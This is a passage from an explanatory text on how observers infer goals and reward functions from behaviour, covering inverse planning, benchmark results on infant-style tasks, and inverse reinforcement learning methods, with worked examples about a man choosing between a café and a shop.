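Most people conclude that it wanted Mexican food, thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, and likes Korean food better than Lebanese. The thing it wanted most never appears in the scene. An observer who looked for goals in the way a run ends, as the one in the previous section did, would list the Korean lunch and miss it. The extended model arrives at the same conclusion as people because only a certain combination of belief and desire makes the walk sensible. If the figure had liked Korean food best, it would have stopped at once, and if it had known there was no Mexican truck, it would have had no reason to look. In two experiments, the model accurately captured people's numerical ratings of what the figure believed and wanted, and simplified versions that left out parts of the reasoning did worse. (How far an observer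 can go wrong about an actor's beliefs is a matter for a later section.)

### Using an ordinary planner

Computing a probability for every action in every state takes a lot of work in a large world. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner found a way to use the planning programs that computer scientists already had, an approach they called *plan recognition as planning*. For each candidate goal G, the observer runs a planner twice. One run finds the cheapest plan for G that includes the observed actions O in the order in which they occurred, and the other finds the cheapest plan for G that does not. If the actions were on the actor's way to G, the first plan should cost no more than the second. Any extra cost is a detour that an actor with that goal would have had no reason to make. In the probabilistic version of the method,

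P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × [cost with O − cost without O])),

and Bayes' rule does the rest.

We can check this against the walk in the grid. A trip to the library takes 3 blocks whether it starts by going east and then north or by going north, so the difference is 0 and P(O | G) is 0.5. A trip to the post office takes 5 blocks if it starts by going east and then north but 3 if it goes straight there, so the difference is 2 and, with β at 1, P(O | G) is 0.12. With equal priors, the probability of the library is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.12), or 81%. The longer calculation gave 82%, but the two methods may not agree so closely elsewhere.

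The observed actions only have to occur somewhere in the plan, in order, so the observer can have missed some of what the actor did. But someone still has to supply the candidate goals. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) describe this as a limit of both plan recognition and Bayesian inverse planning, which typically choose from a finite set or from simple symbolic goals.

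### Programs on the infants' tasks

Gandhi and colleagues turned the infant experiments into a test for programs, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which uses short animations of simple shapes moving around a grid. A program is given eight runs in which a shape behaves consistently, then two versions of a ninth, one expected and one unexpected. It scores a point if it rates the unexpected version as more surprising, so guessing would give 50%.

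Three neural networks tested in 2021, after training on thousands of practice episodes, scored 26%, 48% and 48% on a task modelled on Woodward's experiment. Two mostly predicted that the shape would go to whichever object was nearer. The lowest-scoring network had learned which place the shape went to and ignored which object was there, a mistake that Woodward's infants did not make. All three were good at predicting short paths, but two predicted an efficient path even for a shape that had wandered in every earlier run.

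A year later, *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) presented an inverse-planning program that scored between 96.0% and 99.7% on the benchmark's five tasks, with 99.7% on the one modelled on Woodward. The program uses the softmax planner described above but also learns about each shape from one run to the next. It updates its estimate of how likely the shape is to pick each object as its goal. If the program starts as though it had seen the shape choose each of two objects once, then eight choices of the blue one raise the probability of blue from 1/2 to 9/10. It also estimates β for each shape, so it does not treat another detour as unlikely when a shape has always taken them. When an object is out of reach, the program removes it from the list of goals and divides its probability among the others.

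Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built into their program the assumptions that shapes have goals and preferences and that each move takes effort. They also gave it the positions of the objects and walls as data, whereas the neural networks of 2021 had to work from video frames and learn from examples. The score shows that these assumptions are enough to pass the test, but not that a program could learn them from observation.

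Infants did less well than the benchmark would suggest. In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues showed the animations to 11-month-olds and collected 288 responses over six tasks. The infants looked longer when a shape went to a new object, and when a previously efficient shape took a needless detour. Across all six tasks, though, they did not look reliably longer at the unexpected endings. In one task, a shape first fetched a key to remove a barrier, and the infants as a group were not surprised when it went for the key again after the barrier no longer blocked its path. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program scored 98.5% on tasks of this kind. The benchmark's designers decided which endings counted as unexpected, so a near-perfect score measures agreement with the designers, whose expectations about the key seem to have differed from the infants'.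 Stojnic and colleagues suggest that the key was too unfamiliar for infants to understand its purpose. However, the 21 infants whose attention had dropped by half during the earlier runs, a sign that they had absorbed what happened in them, did look longer at the unnecessary trip.

### Letting a language model propose the goals

Recent systems replace the fixed list of goals with suggestions from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. Zandonati and colleagues use one that also processes images to teach a robot arm household tasks from one to three demonstrations. The model writes several short computer programs, each a guess at what the demonstrator was trying to do. A guess can include goals, their order and conditions to maintain along the way. For example, after three demonstrations of someone putting kitchen utensils into a pot, the right guess is that the utensils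 should stand upright and go in by order of size.

A planner then scores each guess by how rational the demonstrations would have been if it were true. The score also depends on how specific the guess is. "Put the utensils anywhere" fits every demonstration, but someone with that aim would have had no reason to put them all in the pot, so it would be an unlikely coincidence that they all ended up there. The scores are fed back to the language model, which proposes better guesses, and the cycle repeats. When the robot then did the task with new objects in a new layout, its success rate was higher than that of systems that used a similar model without such scoring, by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three.

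Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, question whether an observer needs to infer goals. They argue that when someone steps onto a pedestrian crossing, it's enough to know what people do at crossings, without working out where that person is going. Their system, ROTE, uses a language model to write short programs that would produce the behaviour seen so far, such as "patrol the border" or "carry toys to the chairs". Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives that action the probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small number, and divides ε among the other actions, so one wrong prediction lowers a program's weight without ruling it out. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to programs that predict well, and combines the forecasts of the best ones.

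Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world and a simulated household. It predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than rival methods, including behavioural cloning and AutoToM, which uses Bayesian inverse planning to weigh beliefs and goals proposed by a language model. In the grid world, ROTE also predicted what human players would do about as well as other people could. These results challenge inverse planning as a way to forecast routine behaviour. But a program such as "wait for green, then cross" is a compact policy, and an observer who has only the program cannot tell whether the pedestrian wants to be safe or fears a fine. Some of ROTE's programs do contain a goal, such as finding all the green blocks, which an observer can read directly from the program.

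### When the program and the judges agree

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a film in which two triangles and a circle move around a box. Viewers see the large triangle chase the other two shapes, which try to get away. A program that reported a chase would agree with nearly everyone, although the shapes want nothing. Most of the actors in this section also want nothing. The circles that jump barriers and the figure looking for lunch are drawings, and the experimenters decided how they would move. When Baker and colleagues' models match people's ratings of such a figure, the models are correct about how viewers interpret it. The figure has no attitudes of its own for the models or the viewers to be right or wrong about.

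Agreement with human judges therefore supports a theory of how observers think, though sometimes only weakly. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers*, Hein and Diepold (2022) trained a different kind of neural network on the benchmark's videos. It matched infants more closely than the earlier networks had, but they found from its errors that it was prone to exploiting shortcuts, so its overall scores overstated what it had learned about goals.

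Checking whether an observer is right about an actor requires evidence of the actor's goal that does not come from other observers. Zandonati and colleagues had such evidence because their demonstrators were carrying out a known task, and the robot failed if it had misunderstood them. But demonstrators are trying to be understood, unlike the woman who walks past the bakery. She might just be short of money, even if the whole street and a well-tested program agreed with the neighbour that she dislikes the bakery.

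## How does inverse reinforcement learning recover a reward function?

Inverse planning picks the most probable goal from a list that somebody has to write. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs no list, because the observer looks for any reward function that would explain the behaviour, such as a liking for cafés combined with a slight dislike of walking.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, defines the problem formally. The observer knows the possible states and actions, the discount factor γ, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The observer also has a record of the actor's behaviour, a long list of entries (s, a, s′), but doesn't know the rewards. The task is to find a reward function r(s, a) under which an actor who decides as the behavioural model assumes would act as the record shows. Kang's examples of such records include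 physicians' treatment decisions, shoppers' use of coupons and the flights of expert helicopter pilots.

Several reward functions always fit the observed behaviour, as the next section explains. The main methods differ in how they choose among these functions and in what they assume about how the actor makes decisions.

### If the actor always does what is best

The control engineer Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of the problem in 1964. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it to machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the actor always takes the best action.

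Let V(s) be the total discounted reward that the actor collects from state s onwards. If rewards depend only on the state, the actor gets the reward of its present state whatever it does next, so only the future can make one action better than another. The actor's usual action a* is therefore best in state s if, for every other action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where each sum runs over the states s′ that could come next. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this condition from the definition of a best action. For a fixed policy, V is a weighted sum of the rewards, so the conditions are linear and a standard optimisation program can find rewards that satisfy them.

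A reward of zero everywhere also makes the observed behaviour optimal, since no action is better than any other for an actor who cares about nothing. Ng and Russell therefore choose the rewards that maximise the gap in value between the actor's usual action and the next best one, summed over all states. Suppose a man at a town square always goes into the café and never into the shop, and the observer allows rewards between −1 and 1. The gap is widest when the café gets 1 and the shop gets −1. These rewards imply that he dislikes the shop as much as he likes the café, although he may like the two almost equally.

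A separate reward for every state is also impractical for a task like driving, where the same situation hardly ever occurs twice. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes another version of Ng and Russell's method for such tasks, which works from recorded runs and defines the reward as a weighted sum of *features*. A feature is something the observer can measure in any state, such as whether the car is in the middle lane. The observer only has to find the weights.

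Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed this into a way of learning from an expert. They remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. Let μ(π) be the list of *feature expectations* of a policy π, meaning how much of each feature the policy can expect to accumulate, with later amounts discounted. If w is the list of weights, then

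total reward of π = w · μ(π),

where the dot means that each weight multiplies its feature and the results are added. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same total reward whatever the weights are. A program that matches the expert's feature expectations will do as well as the expert by the expert's own standards, even if nobody knows those standards.

Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats this until the margin is smaller than a chosen ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then performs within ε of the expert. With k features, observing

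2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

runs is enough for this to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so the method can cope with very large worlds.

Abbeel and Ng point out that the algorithm may never find the expert's actual reward function. An observer who wants to know the actor's attitudes needs that function, although a robot apprentice doesn't. Suppose the neighbour has recorded 1,000 afternoons of a retired man who lives near the square. The man stayed in on 200 afternoons and walked to the square on 800, going on to the café 720 times and the shop 80 times. An apprentice could match these figures by choosing at random each afternoon, with probabilities of 0.20 for staying in, 0.72 for the café and 0.08 for the shop.

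All three outings can be best only if they have equal rewards. An observer who assumes that the man always does what is best must therefore conclude that he has no preference among them, even though he chooses the café nine times as often as the shop. To learn anything from how often he chooses each outing, the observer must allow that he sometimes chooses one that doesn't have the highest reward.

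### Allowing for noise

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir (2007) did this with *Bayesian IRL*. They assumed softmax choice, as in inverse planning, and applied Bayes' rule to whole reward functions instead of goals:

P(r | record) ∝ P(r) × the product, over all recorded choices, of exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)).

Here P(r) is the prior probability of the reward function, and Q*(s, a) is the total reward for taking action a in state s and then always acting optimally. There are too many reward functions to try them all, so the program moves among them at random, spending more time on the more probable ones. The observer can see from the resulting range of reward functions which rewards the observed behaviour leaves uncertain. Later versions save time by looking only for the most probable reward function.

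The assumption is slightly odd, because the actor may take a worse action now but evaluates each option as if it will always take the best action afterwards. *Maximum causal entropy IRL*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008 onwards, avoids this. They start from feature matching. Of the many policies with the same feature expectations as the actor, they choose the most random, so that the observer does not read a pattern into the behaviour that the record doesn't support. They measure randomness by *entropy*, −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s), which is zero if the action is certain and largest if all actions are equally likely.

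An actor who maximises the discounted sum of its rewards plus this entropy will follow the policy

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)),

with

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)),

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The first line is softmax choice with β at 1. The other two lines make up the *soft Bellman equation*. In the ordinary Bellman equation, the value of a state is the largest Q among its actions. The soft value is a little higher because this actor values having several good options, but Kang shows that the difference is at most the logarithm of the number of actions. A program can start with any guess at Q and apply the equation repeatedly. Each round shrinks the largest possible error by at least the factor γ, so the guesses converge on the equation's only solution.

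The *noise scale*, which is 1/β, is therefore also 1 in these formulas.

### The economists' route to the same formulas

Economists had reached these equations earlier with *dynamic discrete choice* models. In 1987 John Rust published a study of Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace a bus company's engines. An observer with the mileage records might see such a manager replace one engine and keep another with the same mileage.

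Rust's explanation was that the observer sees only part of the state, like the neighbour who can't see into the woman's purse. The actor receives r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a *preference shock* known to the actor but hidden from the observer. For example, an engine might have made a strange noise that nobody wrote down. The actor always takes the best action given the shocks, but the observer has to average over them. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer right tail, the softmax formula gives the exact probability that action a has the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). If the shocks have a mean of zero and a scale of 1, the average of that largest value is ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)).

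So the two models have the same softmax policy and the same soft Bellman equation. Kang proves that, for any reward function and discount factor, both models produce the same policy and therefore the same probability for every possible record. An observer could not determine which model is right from any number of such records.

The models nevertheless imply different things about the actor. The economists' model implies that on the 200 afternoons when the retired man stayed in, he most wanted to stay in, perhaps because it was raining. The inferred reward is then an average over many occasions, and what he wanted on a particular afternoon may have been quite different. The entropy model implies that he wants the same things every afternoon and also values variety in his behaviour. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care how random their policies are. They mention an alternative by Matejka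 and McKay, who derive the softmax formula from the effort of learning about one's options, though only for a single choice.

### The café, worked in full

To work out what the retired man wants, we take the noise scale to be 1 and the discount factor to be 0.9, and we assume that staying in, entering the café and entering the shop all end the episode. His choice frequencies determine only the differences between the Q values of the options in each state. We must therefore fix one reward at home and one at the square by assumption. We call these fixed rewards *anchors*, and we set the rewards for staying in and entering the shop to 0.

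The calculation starts at the end and works backwards. At the square, the man enters the café 90% of the time and the shop 10% of the time. Dividing one softmax probability by the other and taking the logarithm leaves the difference between the two Q values, and since both actions end the episode, Q is simply the reward. So

r(café) = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 = 2.20.

The value of being at the square then follows from the soft Bellman equation:

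V(square) = ln(e^2.20 + e^0) = ln(9 + 1) = ln 10 = 2.30.

At home, he walks 80% of the time and stays in 20% of the time. Staying in has a Q of 0, so

Q(walking) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39.

This total consists of the reward for the walk itself and the discounted value of arriving at the square. Subtracting the second part leaves

r(walking) = ln 4 − 0.9 × ln 10 = 1.386 − 2.072 = −0.69.

| | How often he does it | Inferred reward | Inferred attitude |
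|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in | 20% of afternoons | 0 (anchor) | Neutral |
| Walking to the square | 80% of afternoons | −0.69 | Undesired |
| Entering the café | 90% of visits to the square | 2.20 | Desired |
| Entering the shop | 10% of visits to the square | 0 (anchor) | Neutral |

The man walks to the square on four afternoons out of five, but given how much he likes the square, he would go on about 89% of afternoons if he were neutral about the walk. The observer therefore infers that he would rather not have to walk. An observer who ranked his actions by frequency would have concluded that walking was among his favourite things.

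The exact figure depends on the assumptions. Bayesian IRL assumes that the man expects to make the best choice once he reaches the square. Under that assumption, the square is worth only 2.20 and the best-fitting reward for walking is −0.59. If the noise scale were 2 instead of 1, every reward in the table would double. The choice of anchors can change the sign of the reward for walking. If we had fixed the reward for staying in at 1 instead of 0, the reward for walking would have been 0.31.

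The method also works poorly for actions the actor never takes. If the man had not gone into the shop on any of the 1,000 afternoons, the observer would have had to divide by zero, and the café's estimated reward would have been infinite. To avoid this, programs may keep the estimated probabilities slightly above zero.

### Adjusting the weights step by step

Most problems are too large to solve backwards by hand. A program can instead start with a guess at the weights of the features and adjust them until the record becomes as probable as possible. With maximum-entropy IRL, the direction of the adjustment has a simple form. For each feature,

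change in weight ∝ observed count − expected count.

The observed count of a feature is how much of it the actor accumulated on average, and the expected count is how much an actor with the current weights would accumulate. Both counts discount later occurrences. If the actor visits cafés more often than an actor with the current weights would, the program raises the weight of cafés. The program stops when the observed and expected counts match for every feature.

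Suppose the program starts with all the retired man's rewards at 0. It then predicts that he will walk on 65% of afternoons, because having two options at the square makes walking slightly better than staying in, and that he will end up in the café on 33%. The observed figures are 80% and 72%, so the program raises the rewards of both walking and the café. As the café's reward increases, however, it becomes a sufficient reason to walk. The program then predicts more walking than was observed, so it lowers the reward of walking until it reaches −0.69. If the program stopped too early, it could wrongly give walking a positive reward.

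After each adjustment, the program has to solve the soft Bellman equation again to compute new expected counts. This is slow in a large world and impossible if the observer doesn't know how actions change the state.

### Adversarial methods and the disabled ant

Adversarial methods avoid this calculation by training two programs against each other. One learns a policy that imitates the actor. The other, the *discriminator*, learns to classify states and actions as coming from the actor or the imitator. Training alternates between the two until the discriminator does no better than chance.

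*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon (2016), produces good imitators this way but no reward function. At the end of training its discriminator gives the answer 0.5 for everything. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present a method, AIRL, whose discriminator has a reward function built into it. The discriminator computes the probability that an action came from the actor as

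D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where π is the imitator's policy and f is a function that the discriminator learns. The imitator is trained to maximise ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f − ln π(a | s). Averaged over the imitator's actions, the second term is the entropy of its policy, so the imitator is maximising reward plus entropy, as in maximum-entropy IRL, with f as the reward.

But when the imitator matches the actor, D is 0.5 everywhere, so f must equal ln π(a | s), the logarithm of the actor's policy. For the retired man, f would be ln 0.8 = −0.22 for walking and ln 0.2 = −1.61 for staying in. These numbers reproduce his behaviour perfectly as long as his surroundings don't change. Suppose roadworks close the square, so that a walk leads nowhere and ends the episode. An actor with rewards of −0.22 and −1.61 would still set out on 80% of afternoons, while one with the rewards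 from the table, −0.69 and 0, would do so on only 33%. The logarithm of the man's policy includes the value of reaching the café, even when he can no longer get there.

Fu and colleagues deal with this by splitting f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The part with h is a *shaping term*. It adds to the reward when the actor moves to a state with a high h and subtracts from it when the actor leaves one. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding such a term to the rewards never changes which policy is best. The discriminator can therefore use h to represent how good each state is in this particular world, leaving g to represent what the actor wants for its own sake. If the outcome of each action is certain, the true reward depends only on the state and the states are sufficiently connected, then g equals the true reward apart from a constant, and h equals the value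 V apart from a constant.

They tested this with a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant". They first trained an expert ant to run forwards and used AIRL to infer a reward from its behaviour. They then shrank and disabled two of the front legs and trained a new policy for the altered body using only the inferred reward. The original ant had run sideways, but the disabled one learned to turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130, while a policy trained with GAIL to imitate the healthy ant scored −59 and did not move forwards. An ant trained on the true reward scored 316, so the inferred reward captured the aim but was still a poor substitute for the true one.

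The separation also means that g can't express a dislike of walking, because g depends only on the state, and the man is at home whether he decides to walk or stay in. On a running task where nothing changed between training and test, AIRL scored 892 when restricted to states and 1,840 when it also considered actions. For simple imitation, AIRL with actions and GAIL did about equally well, so the extra structure is useful mainly when the world or the actor's body will change.

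### Route planning for the whole world

The largest published application of IRL is in Google Maps. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, each of about 200 million states is a stretch of road, and an action is a turn onto the next one. The destination has a reward of zero and the stretches of road generally have negative rewards, so the best route is the one with the highest total reward. Only the destination differs from trip to trip, so the same reward function works for all of them. Once Google's researchers have computed a reward for every stretch of road, an ordinary route-finding program can find the best route.

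The 110 million trips, and another 10 million used for validation, came from the same two-week period. The largest reward function has 360 million parameters. It combines a neural network, which takes features such as travel time, distance, surface and speed limit as input, with a separate correction for each stretch of road. The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a model for each. Models did worse outside their own regions, which suggests that drivers' preferences vary from place to place.

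The researchers also had to decide how far ahead to treat a driver's choices as noisy. Maximum-entropy IRL considers every possible path to the destination, which takes a lot of computation, while Bayesian IRL assumes that the driver takes the best route after the next turn. Their own algorithm assumes softmax choice for the next H steps and the best route from there on. It was most accurate when H was 10, and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, compares this to how people plan the next hour in detail and the next five years roughly.

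The existing method chose the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns. It predicted the exact route of 42.8% of car trips worldwide, and using the inferred rewards raised this to 49.6%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 55.6% in a test in nine cities. The choice of algorithm mattered much less than the reward function. The new algorithm beat the next-best IRL algorithm by only 0.4% for cars, but replacing a simple weighted sum of features with the full reward function raised the new algorithm's accuracy in the nine cities from 45.5% to 50.3%.

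One of the corrections shows that a learned reward doesn't always reflect a preference. A road in Nottingham has a large gate that is almost never closed. Google's map listed the road as private property and sent people on a long detour, but drivers regularly went straight through, so the program learned a large positive reward for the stretch with the gate. The program could adjust only the reward function, so it used a high reward to compensate for the map's error. This improved the directions, even though drivers may not care about the gate at all.

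Another weakness of the record is that the trips came from people who were navigating with Google Maps, so some of them may have taken a road because the app told them to. The researchers acknowledge that their program will inevitably learn some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want.

### Recovering rewards with ordinary prediction tools

IRL programs have traditionally had to search for a reward function and solve a planning problem at every step of the search. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that an observer who accepts the softmax model can split the work into two standard tasks. The first is classification, in which the observer predicts how likely the actor is to take each action in each state and records the logarithm of each probability, ln π(a | s). These logarithms are themselves a reward function that fits the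 behaviour, as the roadworks example showed, but they do not satisfy the anchors.

The second task is regression, which means predicting a number. The observer estimates how much of ln π an actor would accumulate by taking action a now and the anchor action at every later step. If all anchors have a reward of 0, this total satisfies

Q(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + γ × the expected Q of the anchor action in the next state.

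The reward of each action is its Q minus the Q of the anchor action in the same state. Applied to the retired man, this gives the same rewards as before (apart from rounding):

| | ln π | Q | Q of the anchor in that state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop (anchor) | −2.30 | −2.30 | −2.30 | 0 |
| Café | −0.11 | −0.11 | −2.30 | 2.20 |
| Staying in (anchor) | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.61 | 0 |
| Walking | −0.22 | −0.22 + 0.9 × (−2.30) = −2.30 | −1.61 | −0.69 |

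The observer can use any good prediction program for either task and does not need to search over reward functions. It can also fix the average reward in each state instead of using an anchor action, which helps when there is no obvious "do nothing" option or when the actor rarely chooses it.

In a simulation with 40 actions, an earlier method that learned mainly from the anchor action had a mean squared error above 4, while the new one stayed below 0.5. Another simulation, with 20 actions, added a second dataset that recorded how well things turned out in each state but not what the actor did. Using this dataset to fix the average rewards cut the error from 0.44 to 0.21. Both tests used artificial actors that followed the softmax model, so they show that the calculation works, but not that people's rewards are as easy to recover.

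### Rewards written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the reward function as a short Python program. People can read from the program what the actor is supposed to want, which they can't do with a neural network of millions of parameters, even if it predicts well. *GRACE* gives the language model examples of expert behaviour, and the model writes several candidate programs. Each candidate is scored, with a measure based on AIRL's discriminator, on how well it gives high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to others. The language model then revises the code using the states that a candidate got wrong, and *GRACE* keeps the best versions for the next round.

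Sapora and colleagues tried this on 20 tasks in a simulated grid world, such as opening two doors in the right order. Eight expert runs per task were enough to find rewards that perfectly separated the expert's successes from other states. Agents trained on these rewards opened the two doors every time, while GAIL succeeded 37% of the time after training on 2,000 runs. The inferred rewards were less useful on a task that involved finding a matching door, where agents trained on them succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward.

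The method needs so few examples partly because a language model already contains a lot of information about what people try to do. In the grid world, it also relies on the assumption used for the block-stacking observer in section 2. Sapora and colleagues count only the last state of each expert run as a success, because these tasks end when the agent succeeds. The method works less well when a state is a long list of numbers. On a simulated humanoid robot, agents trained on the written rewards scored about 5,900 at best, while GAIL scored about 6,500 with 200 expert runs. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about so many numbers.

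## How much of a reward function does behaviour determine?

We inferred that the retired man would rather not have to walk, but only after setting two of his rewards to 0 ourselves. Other settings would have fitted his behaviour equally well. We could not find out which setting was right by watching him for longer, or even by learning exactly how he makes decisions. When even unlimited data leave several reward functions possible, researchers call this *partial identifiability*.

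To see how far it extends, suppose the softmax model describes the man correctly, with the same noise scale and discount factor as before, and that the observer knows his policy exactly.

### Choices reveal only differences

As the café calculation showed, how often an actor chooses each action in a state reveals only the differences between the actions' Q values. Adding the same number to the Q value of every action in that state would not change the actor's behaviour. The man's choices at the square show that the café is worth 2.20 more to him than the shop, but not whether he is glad to be at the square. According to *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026), demonstrations in general give an exact ranking of the actions within a state but do not show how good one state is compared with another.

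In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) compare the number of unknown rewards with the number of values the policy supplies. With n states and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The observer can therefore choose one number per state freely. The café example has four rewards and two observed frequencies, so we needed two anchors.

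### Potential shaping

We can now describe all the reward functions that fit. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for the end of the episode, and change the rewards to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the expected h(s′) − h(s).

This is *potential shaping*, and h is the *potential*. The shaping term in AIRL has the same form. To check that it leaves a softmax policy unchanged, guess that the new value of every state is V(s) − h(s) and put this into the soft Bellman equation. The expected h(s′) then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and what remains is

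Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − h(s).

Every Q in state s has fallen by the same amount, so the choice probabilities don't change. The soft value of the state has also fallen by h(s), as we guessed.

When the actor enters a state with potential h, shaping adds γ × h to its reward. One step later, shaping subtracts h, which was worth γ × h at the time of entry, so the two cancel. The subtraction is the same whatever the actor does next, so it can't influence the actor's choice. The end of the episode needs a potential of 0 because no later step would cancel what shaping adds there, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) also states. If we gave the end a potential of 1 and every other state 0, the man would walk on 79% of afternoons instead of 80%.

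Now let h be 1 at the square and 0 at home. The reward for walking rises by 0.9 × 1, from −0.69 to 0.21, and the rewards for the café and the shop each fall by 1. The table also shows the case where h at the square is 3.

| | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walking to the square | −0.69 | 0.21 | 2.01 |
| Entering the café | 2.20 | 1.20 | −0.80 |
| Entering the shop | 0 | −1 | −3 |

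With h at 0, the man puts up with the walk to get to the café. With h at 1, he likes both the walk and the café but dislikes the shop. With h at 3, he enjoys the walk so much that he goes out even though he would rather not enter either place, and he picks the café because he dislikes it less. In all three cases, he walks on 80% of afternoons and chooses the café nine times out of ten.

Cao and colleagues prove that there are no other possibilities. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and for any values V that the observer cares to assign to the states, exactly one reward function produces both:

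r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × the expected V(s′).

So the observer can assign any value to each state and still fit the behaviour perfectly. If all the values are 0, the formula gives ln π, the reward function that went wrong when roadworks closed the square. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that behaviour does not limit rewards in situations the actor never encounters.

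### "Neutral" needs a zero point

In every column, a trip to the café, counting both the walk and the discounted visit, is worth 1.29 more to the man than staying in, and a trip to the shop is worth 0.69 less. Behaviour therefore determines how he compares whole outings but not which part of an outing he likes.

Even whole outings are desired or undesired only relative to staying in, whose reward we set to 0. If we let h at home be 2, staying in has a reward of −2, the trip to the café −0.71 and the trip to the shop −2.69. He now dislikes all three options and goes to the café because he dislikes it least. Behaviour alone doesn't determine where zero is, so the observer has to choose it before calling any action neutral.

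Behaviour also doesn't determine the scale of the rewards. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers model people's routes and activities, points out that rescaling the rewards can leave behaviour unchanged if the noise scale changes to match.

If the actor goes on acting for ever, adding the same constant to every reward just moves the zero point. A constant c raises the value of every state by c / (1 − γ), so the differences between states stay the same and so does the policy. But according to the same review, a constant is harmless only if episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled. Going to the square takes the man two steps and staying in takes one, so if every reward rises by 1, he collects the bonus twice by going out. He would then walk on 91% of afternoons, compared with 62% if every reward fell by 1.

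The observed 80% rules out both of these shifts, but it doesn't determine where zero falls on the reward scale. Rewards of 3 for staying in, 1.41 for walking, 3.20 for the café and 1 for the shop fit his behaviour perfectly, and they imply that he likes everything he does.

### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

A helper who plans the man's afternoons could use any of these reward functions, because going to the café is the best plan under all of them. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove more generally that if two reward functions produce the same softmax policy, they also rank all possible policies in the same order, provided that the world and the discount factor stay the same. This holds for the softmax models used in both Bayesian IRL and maximum causal entropy IRL.

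If the reward can also depend on how an action turns out, there is a further ambiguity. Suppose half of a man's walks turn out sunny and half wet, and he can't tell in advance which it will be. A reward of 1 for every walk then produces the same behaviour as 3 for a sunny walk and −1 for a wet one, because only the average affects what he does.

Predicting what he will do after a change is riskier. The next table gives the share of afternoons on which he would walk under each of the three reward functions above.

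| Change | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The café gets worse, and its reward falls by 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| The shop closes | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Roadworks close the square, so a walk leads nowhere and ends the episode | 33% | 55% | 88% |
| He becomes less patient, and γ falls to 0.5 | 61% | 70% | 84% |

If the café gets worse or the shop closes, the man still repays every advance in full, because his remaining actions lead where they led before and he is as patient as before. With the roadworks, he keeps the advance for walking because he never reaches the square where he would have repaid it. If he is less patient, the repayment weighs less than the advance. Rawat and Rust note that economists have identified important classes of prediction that are reliable even when the reward function is not fully known.

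Skalse and Abate show that after any change, however slight, to the effects of actions or the discount factor, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour differ as much as any two reward functions can in the new situation. In their example, a walker on slippery ground steps right and lands, with equal probability, straight to the right or on either of the two right-hand diagonals. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 3 and 1 for the diagonals. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour. On dry ground, where every step goes straight, the walker goes right under the first reward function and left under the second.

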